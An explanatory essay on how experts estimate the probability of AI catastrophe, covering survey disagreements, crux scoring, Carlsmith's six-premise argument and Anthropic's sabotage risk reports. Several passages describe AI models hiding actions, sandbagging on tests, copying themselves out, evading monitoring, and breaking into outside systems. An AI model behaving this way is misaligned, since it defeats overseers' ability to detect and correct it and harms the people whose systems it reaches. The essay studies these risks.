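In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that experts' estimates of the probability of AI extinction shouldn't be trusted. Insurers can count past accidents, but no past event resembles AI extinction closely enough to count. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids using physics and observation, but AI has no comparable theory. Forecasters are left with subjective judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor think a good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence of skill with rare and unprecedented events, for which forecasters have no record.

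Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, on political grounds, that a government that restricts what people can do owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. An official who cites a p(doom) has no evidence to show someone who thinks the number is a hundred times too high. Presenting the number as a measurement makes this worse, because it gives a guess the authority of a calculation. They still favour government action, but through policies whose value doesn't depend on which estimate is right.

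In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts replies to critics who say that AI experts have no valid basis for such predictions. It argues that any policy already rests on a guess about the future. A government that leaves AI alone is assuming that the risk is small enough to ignore, and it would be better to compare that assumption with the guesses of many well-informed people than to leave it unexamined. AI Impacts accepts that the forecasts are rough, and thinks they are often better used as a reason for urgent, more careful study than as exact numbers to act on. The surveys also show that some people who work in AI are worried about extinction, contrary to a common assumption that nobody in the field is.

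The reply is right that a decision implies something about probability, but what it implies is usually a limit, which is much easier to defend than a number. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, about a year of the world's output, and a policy would remove a tenth of the risk. This is the most that the policy could cost and still be worth having:

| Probability of catastrophe | Highest worthwhile cost |
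|---|---|
| 12% (the tournament's AI specialists) | $1.2 trillion |
| 2.1% (its superforecasters) | $210 billion |
| 0.001% (a strong sceptic) | $100 million |

The specialists, the superforecasters and the sceptic would all support a policy that costs $50 million. At $50 billion the sceptic would object, and at $500 billion only the specialists would still be in favour. The size of the loss and the effect of the policy are guesses too, so the real range is wider than the table shows.

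Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest against expensive or highly restrictive policies, where the choice depends on which group is right. It is weak against cheap ones, such as requiring developers to report serious incidents, which are worth having on almost any of these estimates and would also produce some of the missing evidence. A government that halted AI development for years because of a 5% survey median would be relying on a number that doubled when AI Impacts changed the wording. The superforecasters' 0.38% would also be a weak reason to rule out a halt, because they made larger errors about AI progress than the specialists did.

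## Finding out why researchers disagree, and combining their answers

In the persuasion tournament, AI specialists and superforecasters argued for months and still gave very different probabilities of extinction. An organiser can average such answers, but the average doesn't show whether the two sides disagree about the facts or answered different questions. It helps to find that out first, because some disagreements disappear once people agree on terms, and others show what evidence to look for.

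### Where disagreements come from

Different definitions are the easiest cause to fix. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A colleague who says 50% by 2100 sounds far more worried. But if the risk stayed at 10% per decade, the chance of extinction by 2100 would be

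1 − 0.9^7.4 ≈ 54%

so the two might hold the same view. Some people give no deadline at all. One researcher quoted in If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* gives a 50% chance over "an undefined time period".

Researchers may also disagree because they have seen different evidence. A developer's employee may have used a model that outsiders have only read about. If they still disagree after sharing what they know, the disagreement has another cause.

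Researchers often disagree because they start from different assumptions. Suppose extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance. The probability of extinction is then 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If survival instead requires five things to go right, each with a 50% chance, the probability of survival is about 3% and the probability of extinction is about 97%. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so the answer depends almost entirely on which outcome a person treats as the default.

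Researchers also differ in how much they trust theory. Some think a sound argument with several steps can justify worry about something that has never happened. Others have seen many such arguments fail and want a demonstration, or a record of similar predictions that came true.

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper about AI debates on the Lex Fridman Podcast, classifies each side's premises as definitional, factual, causal or moral. Moral premises matter for policy but shouldn't affect an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. For example, two people can agree that the risk is 1% and disagree about whether anyone may impose it on the public.

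Finally, people defer to their colleagues. In 2024 the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton said he thought the existential risk from AI was above 50%. He didn't usually give that figure because others thought the risk was lower, and when he took into account the opinions of everyone he knew, he put it at 10 to 20%.

Deference can be sensible. Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people can't disagree if they start from the same assumptions, know each other's probabilities and know that the others are rational. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes this result and the doubts about applying it to real disputes, where people rarely start from the same assumptions. But an organiser who averages figures like Hinton's lower one counts his colleagues' views twice, once in their own answers and again in his. Asking everyone for their numbers both before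 and after allowing for other people's views avoids this problem.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned, to try to find out which of these causes mattered most (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

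The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's views.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

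| Median probability | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

Extensive discussion barely narrowed the gap between the concerned participants and the sceptics. The size of the gap is not itself a finding, because the institute chose people who disagreed. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to that spring's policy response to AI rather than to anything the sceptics had said.

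Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's best arguments well. Different expectations about whether powerful AI will arrive don't seem to explain it either. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

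The groups disagreed much more about how quickly and how completely AI would take over. The median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics. The median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 32% among concerned participants and 1% among sceptics. This 32-fold difference is large, but much smaller than the final difference on existential catastrophe, which was about 170-fold.

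The gap nearly closed when the institute extended the period to a thousand years and added outcomes such as a halving of the population or very low human well-being. The medians were then 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. A survey limited to extinction this century can therefore overstate how much people disagree about whether AI is dangerous.

### How to score a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would bring two disagreeing people closer to agreement. The institute looked for cruxes that events would settle by 2030, so that nobody would have to wait until 2100 for an answer. Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising ones.

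A good crux must have a real chance of going either way, and the answer must change somebody's mind. The institute's first score combines the two for one person. Let U be the catastrophe and C the event that the crux asks about. Then

Score = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D measures how far the person's probability moves from p to q, and is zero if the answer doesn't change it. To make scores comparable, the institute divides them by the score of a perfect crux, which would reveal for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

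Suppose Alice gives the catastrophe a 20% chance, and gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate of the catastrophe will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. This crux scores 2.1% of the maximum, about the same as the concerned group's best questions.

A second score measures whether resolving a crux would bring two people's views closer together. The institute calculated it for every pair of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The crux that scored best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment.

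Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, a concerned participant (both names are aliases), were the median pair on this question. They began 22.7 percentage points apart.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which the institute combined into 22.2%. The gap they should expect is therefore

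0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7

or about one point less than before. The institute's own score, which uses logarithms, puts the reduction at about 5%. So the best crux they found would leave roughly 95% of the disagreement in place. It also wouldn't bring Blake and Yael together by frightening Blake. They would move closer only if METR found nothing and Yael relaxed.

Part of the reason is mathematical. To be consistent, a person's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of reaching 1%, because 10% × 1% is already 0.1%. Firm sceptics must therefore expect almost no question to change their estimate much, however open-minded they are.

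The answers to other questions show what each group trusts. These are the median probabilities of existential catastrophe that participants expected to give after each answer:

| Question, with a deadline around 2030 | Concerned: yes / no | Sceptics: yes / no |
|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the abilities above | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their p(doom) | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
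| The median superforecaster's p(doom) reaches 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 2% / 23.8% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematics problems | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

A theoretical solution would remove most of the concerned group's worry but would not change the median sceptic's estimate. A demonstration of dangerous abilities would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold. For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Participants could be deferring to their peers, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that they would take such a change as a sign of important new evidence.

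### What has happened to the cruxes

The mathematics question appears to be settled. The list included the Millennium Prize problems and the open problems that David Hilbert posed in 1900. The Riemann hypothesis is in both sets, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it with Claude in November 2026. Under the rules, a panel decides whether an AI was responsible for a solution, and no ruling seems to be public.

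The sceptics had given this outcome a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, so the sceptics made the better forecast about AI progress. But neither group expected the answer to change its view of the risk much, so the result was a poor crux, however surprising mathematicians found it.

Another question that came close was whether a developer would try to disable or destroy one of its own expensive models after the model sought power. Hacking on the model's own initiative counted as seeking power. Claude models did break into outside systems in 2026, but for the answer to be yes, the developer must also try to disable or destroy the model in response. Someone who already expects dangerous AI might see those break-ins as the behaviour the question was about, while a sceptic might see a badly configured test.

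The institute doesn't seem to have asked the 22 participants again, so it isn't known whether they changed their minds as they had predicted. It surveyed a different panel in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that both experts and superforecasters thought a major harmful event caused by AI was more likely than not by 2050. That survey also used different questions and took place before the proof, so it can't show how the proof affected opinion.

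People may not be able to predict their own changes of mind. Concerned participants expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet several lowered them that spring because of governments' growing interest in AI. Their answers also depended on how long they spent on a question. One question asked about two successive AI disasters, the second larger than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that such disasters would put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37%. After about an hour on nearly the same question, the median was 17%, lower than the group's initial estimate.

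### Does unfamiliarity explain scepticism?

Severin Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests a simpler cause: many AI researchers don't know the arguments. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 responded.

Only 21% said they knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. Field misreads this result in the summary, writing that only 21% had heard of it. In fact, 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, and the rest knew at least a little.

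Field found two clusters of beliefs. People in one tended to see AI as a controllable tool, thought that anyone could switch off a misbehaving system, and considered catastrophic risks overstated. Those in the other saw future AI as an agent that might resist control. The tool group knew less about safety research. For example, 41% of the people less familiar with "scalable oversight" (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that we can always just turn AIs off, compared with 15% of those who knew the concept.

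The link is weak, though. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation (0.23² ≈ 0.05). It is also unclear which causes which, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Field asked respondents to read a short passage, in most cases a warning about technology or AI, and their opinions hardly changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the sceptics in the institute's project spent a median of 80 hours on it, and their opinions hardly changed either. They may have been unusually hard to persuade, since the institute had picked people whose estimates were still below 1% after the persuasion tournament.

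Field's sample supports the claim that even accomplished machine learning researchers can be unfamiliar with safety research. It can't give a reliable figure for the whole field, because about 90% of those invited didn't answer. It is even less reliable for safety researchers, who were about 9% of respondents, or ten people at most. Most of them came from the fellowship programme that also supported the survey.

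The two clusters also overlap more than you would expect from their names. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements.

### Three positions and what would count against them

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about advanced AI for two decades, expects everyone to die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. Its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue that because developers train AI systems rather than designing them piece by piece, the systems end up with goals that nobody chose. They think a superintelligence with such goals would use the resources people need to live, even if it didn't hate anyone. They also argue that humanity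 would have to build superintelligence safely on the first attempt.

Good behaviour by today's models does little to weaken this argument, because MIRI doesn't expect the real test until a system is powerful enough to win. A theory of how training forms goals would be stronger evidence against the argument if researchers could use it to predict, before training a much more capable model, what that model would try to do. The predictions would have to keep coming true as models improved.

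Hubinger thinks current models are fairly well aligned and that the hard problems are still to come. People can still check much of what today's models do and correct it in training. That gets harder when models do work their supervisors can't evaluate, or learn from long tasks in which gaining power helps them succeed. According to Axios, Hubinger says Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

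This view could be wrong in two ways. If researchers found a hidden, lasting aim in a current model that had passed every check, Hubinger's confidence in today's models would be mistaken. The willingness to do harm that Anthropic saw in the 2026 break-ins is mild evidence against that confidence. If present methods kept working on models clearly more capable than their supervisors, the later problems would look easier than Hubinger expects. One team could test this by secretly training harmful aims into such models and seeing whether another team reliably found and removed them.

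Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose basing policy on extinction probabilities, see AI as a "normal technology", a term that also covers important technologies such as electricity. They expect AI to change the world over decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly and have to learn how to use them safely. In their view, an AI system's ability doesn't automatically give it power, because people decide what to let it control and can use familiar safeguards such as audits, restricted access and human approval.

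It would count against this view if, within a few years, companies and governments handed important decisions to AI systems that nobody could effectively supervise. It would count even more if an AI system gained resources and kept them despite competent attempts to stop it. Mathematical proofs and better test scores don't refute the view.

A well-behaved model that proves famous theorems is consistent with all three positions, so it gives nobody much reason to change their mind. People who want to settle the argument would learn more from experiments on supervising very capable models, and from records of how much control organisations give those models.

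### Averaging the answers that remain

Suppose that five researchers have agreed on a definition, shared their evidence and still give a catastrophe probabilities of 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. The mean is 15.2% and the median is 5%. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, first turns each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p). It then multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and turns the result back into a probability:

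(0.001 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.25 × 1)^(1/5) ≈ 0.042

0.042 / 1.042 ≈ 4.0%

All three methods are reasonable, but the highest result is almost four times the lowest. Changing one person's answer shows what each method is sensitive to.

| Change | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 5% | 4.0% |
| The lowest answer becomes one in a billion | 15.2% | 5% | 0.27% |
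| The middle answer rises from 5% to 15% | 17.2% | 15% | 5.1% |
| The highest answer falls from 50% to 15% | 8.2% | 5% | 2.9% |

The mean is right if the organiser thinks that one of the five has the correct probability but has no idea which. It misleads when the highest answer is a mistake or a misreading, because that answer contributes 10 of the mean's 15.2 percentage points. Deference can also distort the mean, as the last row shows for a case where the most worried person does what Hinton did and reports a figure adjusted towards everyone else's.

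Mistaken estimates at either end have little effect on the median, but it also leaves out what people at the ends know. If the researcher at 50% found proof of danger and moved to 99%, the median would still be 5%. In a small group, the median can also jump when one person in the middle revises their estimate.

The geometric mean of odds gives a lot of weight to very small probabilities. This makes sense if the people who give them can tell one in a thousand from one in a billion, but few people can. One sceptic in the institute's project gave 0.0000001%, which is one in a billion, and a single answer like that can outweigh the answers of several worried colleagues. An answer of exactly 0% would make the result zero.

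Organisers should choose a method before they see the answers, and publish every answer with the result. A company that has promised extra safeguards if the risk estimate reaches 10% would add them if it used the mean, but not if it used either of the other methods. Readers who can see all five numbers will notice that the decision depends on the method.

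## Writing the judgment as an argument others can inspect

When five researchers give probabilities ranging from 0.1% to 50%, a reader needs to see the steps that led to each number to decide whom to believe. Researchers often show these steps by splitting one hard question into several smaller ones and answering each.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses an argument with six premises to assess the danger that AI systems permanently take power from humanity. Joseph Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded research on AI risk. His argument is about systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or hacking; make and carry out plans; and understand what they could gain from power over people. Each premise has a deadline of 2070, and its probability assumes that the earlier premises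 are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| **Feasibility:** people will be able to build such systems at a reasonable cost | 65% |
| **Incentives:** there will be strong reasons to build them | 80% |
| **Difficulty:** systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| **Damage:** some systems in use will seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
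| **Disempowerment:** this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| **Catastrophe:** that loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5.1%

Carlsmith reported about 5% and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all six premises, such as scientists building a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He called the numbers unstable but offered them mainly because a vague phrase such as "significant risk" is harder to debate.

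In May 2022 he raised his estimate to above 10%. The note announcing the change gave only the new total, so readers couldn't see which premises had changed. Raising the difficulty premise from 40% to 80% would have been enough, but so would smaller increases in several other premises.

Splitting the estimate lets readers update one part and keep the rest. Someone who thinks recent AI progress has settled the feasibility premise can replace 65% with 100%, which raises the total from 5.1% to 7.9%.

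### Twelve reviewers, twelve totals

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the argument and published twelve of the reviews. The reviewers' totals ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of a little under 3%. Here are four of them next to Carlsmith's.

| | Feasibility | Incentives | Difficulty | Damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
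| Joseph Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Aschenbrenner's overall risk estimate is about a tenth of Carlsmith's, although they gave identical answers on incentives, difficulty and damage. Aschenbrenner expected powerful AI later, thought people could correct its mistakes fairly easily, and thought that systems nobody corrected might have values only slightly different from ours. These three differences lower the estimate by factors of 2.6, 2 and 1.9, which multiply to about ten.

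Thorstad was more confident than Carlsmith that powerful AI was coming. Nearly all of their disagreement is about difficulty, where their answers differ by a factor of 400, and disempowerment, where they differ by a factor of 80. A debate between them should focus on those two premises. If they had compared only their totals, they might have argued about when powerful AI will arrive instead.

Some of the spread in estimates may come from how the premises are worded. Carlsmith admits that they aren't precise enough for a prediction market, and one anonymous reviewer gave the catastrophe premise a probability far below 0.1%, possibly after misreading it.

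### Does multiplying push the answer down?

Critics of this method say splitting a risk into many steps makes it look smaller than it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI called this the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give any single step a very high probability, so every extra step lowers the product. If someone gives each step 80%, six steps multiply to 26% and twelve to 7%, even if the twelve are the original six, each split in two.

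It is also hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have already happened. By the time Carlsmith's disempowerment premise applies, AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, and people's responses to earlier warnings have failed. Someone who pictures today's institutions facing the next stage will be too optimistic. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises is false, which Carlsmith adjusts for.

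Nate Soares, also of MIRI, made the sharpest criticism in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He praised the report and agreed that the risk was at least 5%, but thought that number much too low. He thinks survival, rather than catastrophe, requires many things to go right. Lifland similarly complained that Carlsmith asked how to avoid a catastrophe instead of how to reach a state where one is very unlikely.

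Carlsmith had anticipated much of this. He replied that an argument with few premises can hide how many things have to happen, and that some outcomes really do require many conditions. A bias in one method also doesn't show that another is better, since someone who guesses the total directly may be biased too. He added versions with fewer premises and versions about things going well, and adjusted his probabilities until all the versions agreed.

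That removes contradictions, but all the versions could still be too low. A useful check is to estimate the total directly and compare it with the product. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to about 44%, but he put the total at 65%. A gap like this means the person either sees routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out or doesn't trust their answers to the separate questions. Kokotajlo did worry about the multiple-stage fallacy.

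### Safety cases

Carlsmith's argument covers all of AI until 2070. Developers need something similar for a particular model, and some have borrowed the safety case from other industries. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. It starts with a main claim, such as "this model can't give a novice significant help with a cyberattack". Developers split that claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence, such as a test result. They also state their assumptions, for instance that nobody will steal the model and retrain it.

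British industry used safety cases long before AI developers did. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the government required every offshore operator to submit a safety case to a regulator. Operators now had to show that their platforms were safe, whereas previously inspectors had checked them against a list of rules.

Safety cases can also fail badly. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the plane's safety case had missed the key dangers, largely because everyone involved assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe. They had treated the work as paperwork to support a conclusion they already held. An AI company that writes a safety case for a model it has already decided to use could easily do the same.

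In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute published a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. The developer first identifies the ways the model could contribute to serious harm. For each, it chooses proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that a model should be able to do if it could do the harmful thing. It then sets up the tests so that the model performs as well as it can, and reports the results. Every step of this rule-out argument is written down, so a critic can say which one fails.

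The template is less useful once models pass the tests. Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four kinds of argument in 2024. A developer can argue that a model can't cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it wouldn't try, or, for very advanced systems, that people should trust the AI's own advice about safety. As models become more capable, developers have to rely more on controls and on the model's behaviour, which are harder to test than whether a model lacks an ability.

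### How confident should the author be?

A safety case usually ends in a yes or a no, although its authors are rarely certain. In 2025 Stephen Barrett and colleagues tried to attach probabilities to an argument like the institute's. They looked for defeaters, which are reasons that would undermine a claim if true, and had language models act as a Delphi panel to estimate confidence in the lowest-level claims. They found confidence hard to quantify, but the attempt exposed weaknesses that safety case writers could then fix.

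The arithmetic is demanding. Suppose an argument needs ten claims to be true, and the author is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten hold is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Without assuming independence, the author can only say that the chance is at least

1 − (10 × 5%) = 50%

To guarantee 99% confidence in the whole argument this way, the author would need 99.9% confidence in every claim.

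If a claim in the argument is false, the argument no longer gives a reason to believe the model is safe. The model may still be safe, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. So an author should also estimate how large the risk would be if the most important claims were wrong.

### From the pilot to the August report

Anthropic began publishing arguments of this kind about misalignment in October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote one about the models in use that summer, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for later requirements. They concluded that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of the models acting on their own in ways that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

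In its pilot, Anthropic (2025) assessed each pathway to catastrophe separately, stating how much reassurance came from what the model could do, what it tended to do, whether staff would detect and respond to bad behaviour, and factors specific to that pathway. Its evidence was strong against plans that required a model to act reliably for a long time without being caught, and weaker against one-off actions.

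One-off actions are harder to rule out than plans that require many actions. Suppose monitoring has an independent 10% chance of catching each harmful action. A single action then escapes notice 90% of the time, while a plan that takes 30 such actions escapes notice about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰).

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 organised the evidence under general claims. Anthropic argued from its experience with earlier models and how it had trained this one, from its alignment assessment, and from the model's inability to undermine that assessment. Anthropic's company-wide report of the same month used the same claims. In the April update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged that the model was willing to misbehave to finish difficult tasks, and that earlier versions had in rare cases actively hidden what they did. Anthropic still didn't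 believe the model was good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence.

By August that last point had become the first claim in the argument. The August report also set out the risk as a sum, which the earlier ones hadn't done.

### The August argument

Anthropic begins with eight pathways by which a misaligned model could make a later catastrophe more likely. In general terms, a model could:

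- do deliberately poor work on safety research
- undermine particular safety projects
- put hidden weaknesses into code that would help future misaligned models
- tamper with the data used to train future models
- copy itself out of the company and operate on its own
- keep running inside the company without permission
- undermine research at other AI developers
- undermine decisions in major governments

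Anthropic defines misalignment as any computation inside a model that could affect its output and that either a reasonable, fully informed person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable, or goes against the principles Anthropic has published for Claude. The definition excludes honest mistakes and careless code.

Anthropic then divides the risk from these pathways into three parts. The first is known misalignment, which staff already have reason to think exists, such as the model's willingness to cut corners on a hard task. The other two parts cover severe misalignment that nobody has found. Pervasive misalignment would affect the model in a wide range of situations, so training or testing should reveal it, while context-dependent misalignment would appear only in situations narrow enough for the tests to have missed.

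For each part, the risk is

probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × fraction of the harm left unmitigated

The last factor is the share of the harm that monitoring and other safeguards would not prevent. Each of the eight claims either supports one of these factors or justifies leaving something out of the sum.

| | Claim | Role in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Supports most of the other claims |
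| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Harm, for known misalignment |
| 3 | Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Probability, for pervasive misalignment |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Probability and harm, for context-dependent misalignment |
| 5 | Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Unmitigated fraction, for both |
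| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from pervasive misalignment | Unmitigated fraction, for pervasive misalignment |
| 7 | The threat modelling is sufficient | Justifies leaving out other pathways |
| 8 | Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Justifies leaving out sabotage of the training by people or AI |

Anthropic mostly describes the factors in words such as "low" and "very unlikely", which readers can't multiply. The numbers below are invented to show how the calculation works. A harm of 1 means a full catastrophe.

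| Part | Probability | Expected harm | Fraction unmitigated | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.02% |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.005 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25% |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.10% |
| Total | | | | 0.37% |

With these numbers, about two-thirds of the risk comes from a kind of misalignment that nobody has seen. Known misalignment certainly exists but contributes almost nothing. Halving the harm from it might take the company a lot of work and would lower the total risk by only 0.01 percentage points.

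The calculation therefore depends heavily on Claim 3, for which Anthropic gives four reasons. It hasn't found pervasive misalignment in earlier models. When it deliberately trained models to misbehave, the results were easy to notice. It thinks the way it trained the current models was somewhat unlikely to cause the problem. Its assessment of the finished models didn't find the problem either. Anthropic says two of these reasons make pervasive misalignment "unlikely" and the other two make it "somewhat unlikely". It concludes from all four that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely".

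As with overlapping checks, the four reasons are worth little more than one if a single mistake could make them all fail together.

### Why so much depends on covert capabilities

If a model had strong covert capabilities, several parts of Anthropic's argument would be weaker. Anthropic defines these capabilities as a model's ability to intentionally undermine the oversight that the company uses to evaluate the model's behaviour and limit harm. Finding nothing wrong with earlier models, or in the assessment of current ones, is reassuring only if the models couldn't have hidden problems. Claim 5 rests partly on the expectation that a model would need many attempts to do serious harm and that staff would detect at least one, so it also depends on models being unable to hide what they do.

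If Claim 1 is false, then, several factors change at once. Suppose that the probability of unknown pervasive misalignment is really 0.05 and that safeguards would leave 0.9 of the harm. The middle part of the sum becomes

0.05 × 1 × 0.9 = 4.5%

and the total rises from 0.37% to 4.6%. Raising the unmitigated fraction to 0.9 in the other two parts as well would increase it only a little further, to 5.0%.

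Nobody can be certain about Claim 1, so an assessor should average the two totals. If q is the probability that the claim is false, the risk is

(1 − q) × 0.37% + q × 4.6%

At q = 10%, this is about 0.8%, more than twice the result if Claim 1 is assumed to be true. Once q is above about 7%, most of the total risk comes from the possibility that Claim 1 is wrong. Better evidence for Claim 1 then helps more than further work on the other claims.

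Anthropic's evidence for Claim 1 comes mainly from tests in which models did badly at reasoning without writing it down and at concealing what they were doing. A model good enough at concealment might do badly on purpose. The tests are therefore most convincing when other evidence, such as the way a model fails at ordinary work, also suggests that it couldn't deceive the testers this way. Mowshowitz doubts that the tests show much, but thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now and will become less so as models improve.

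### Objections to the August argument

Mowshowitz points out that the equations are true by definition. Misalignment is either known or unknown, and either pervasive or not, so these cases must add up to the whole. Any expected harm can also be written as a probability times a size times the fraction that gets through. Like Carlsmith's product, these equations are not evidence that the risk is low.

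An equation that is true by definition can still make gaps in an argument easier to find. Anthropic has to defend each factor separately, and readers can check whether it has. For instance, Anthropic makes no claim about how much harm unknown pervasive misalignment would do, so the invented table assumes the worst. Jurkovic and colleagues, working for METR, reviewed the argument from the written report alone, which they couldn't have done if Anthropic had published only a rating.

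More seriously, several of the inputs are still best guesses. Mowshowitz thinks the case for Claim 4 amounts to little more than Anthropic's experience so far. He rejects Claim 6 because if pervasive misalignment went undetected, Anthropic would have badly misunderstood its models, and safeguards designed with that misunderstanding would be unlikely to work. He had expected stronger arguments for the claims generally, so reading them made him slightly less confident that the risk was low.

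The distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment may also be less reassuring than it looks. Anthropic treats context-dependent misalignment as less dangerous because it appears in fewer situations. But Mowshowitz notes that those situations might be ones in which a model is confident that nobody is testing it, or has a lot to gain. Tests would then rarely reveal the misalignment, even though it would be common when the stakes were high.

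The list of pathways may omit the one that leads to a catastrophe. Mowshowitz objects to Claim 7 because Anthropic chose the eight pathways and then prepared for them, so its success there is weak evidence of how it would handle a ninth. He compares this to testing a model on questions it has already seen. A fairer test would be to have outsiders think of new pathways and see whether the existing safeguards already cover them. He also thinks the list puts too little emphasis on harm that a model does incidentally while pursuing some other goal. He saw mostly this kind of harm in the events at OpenAI that led to its models hacking the AI company Hugging Face.

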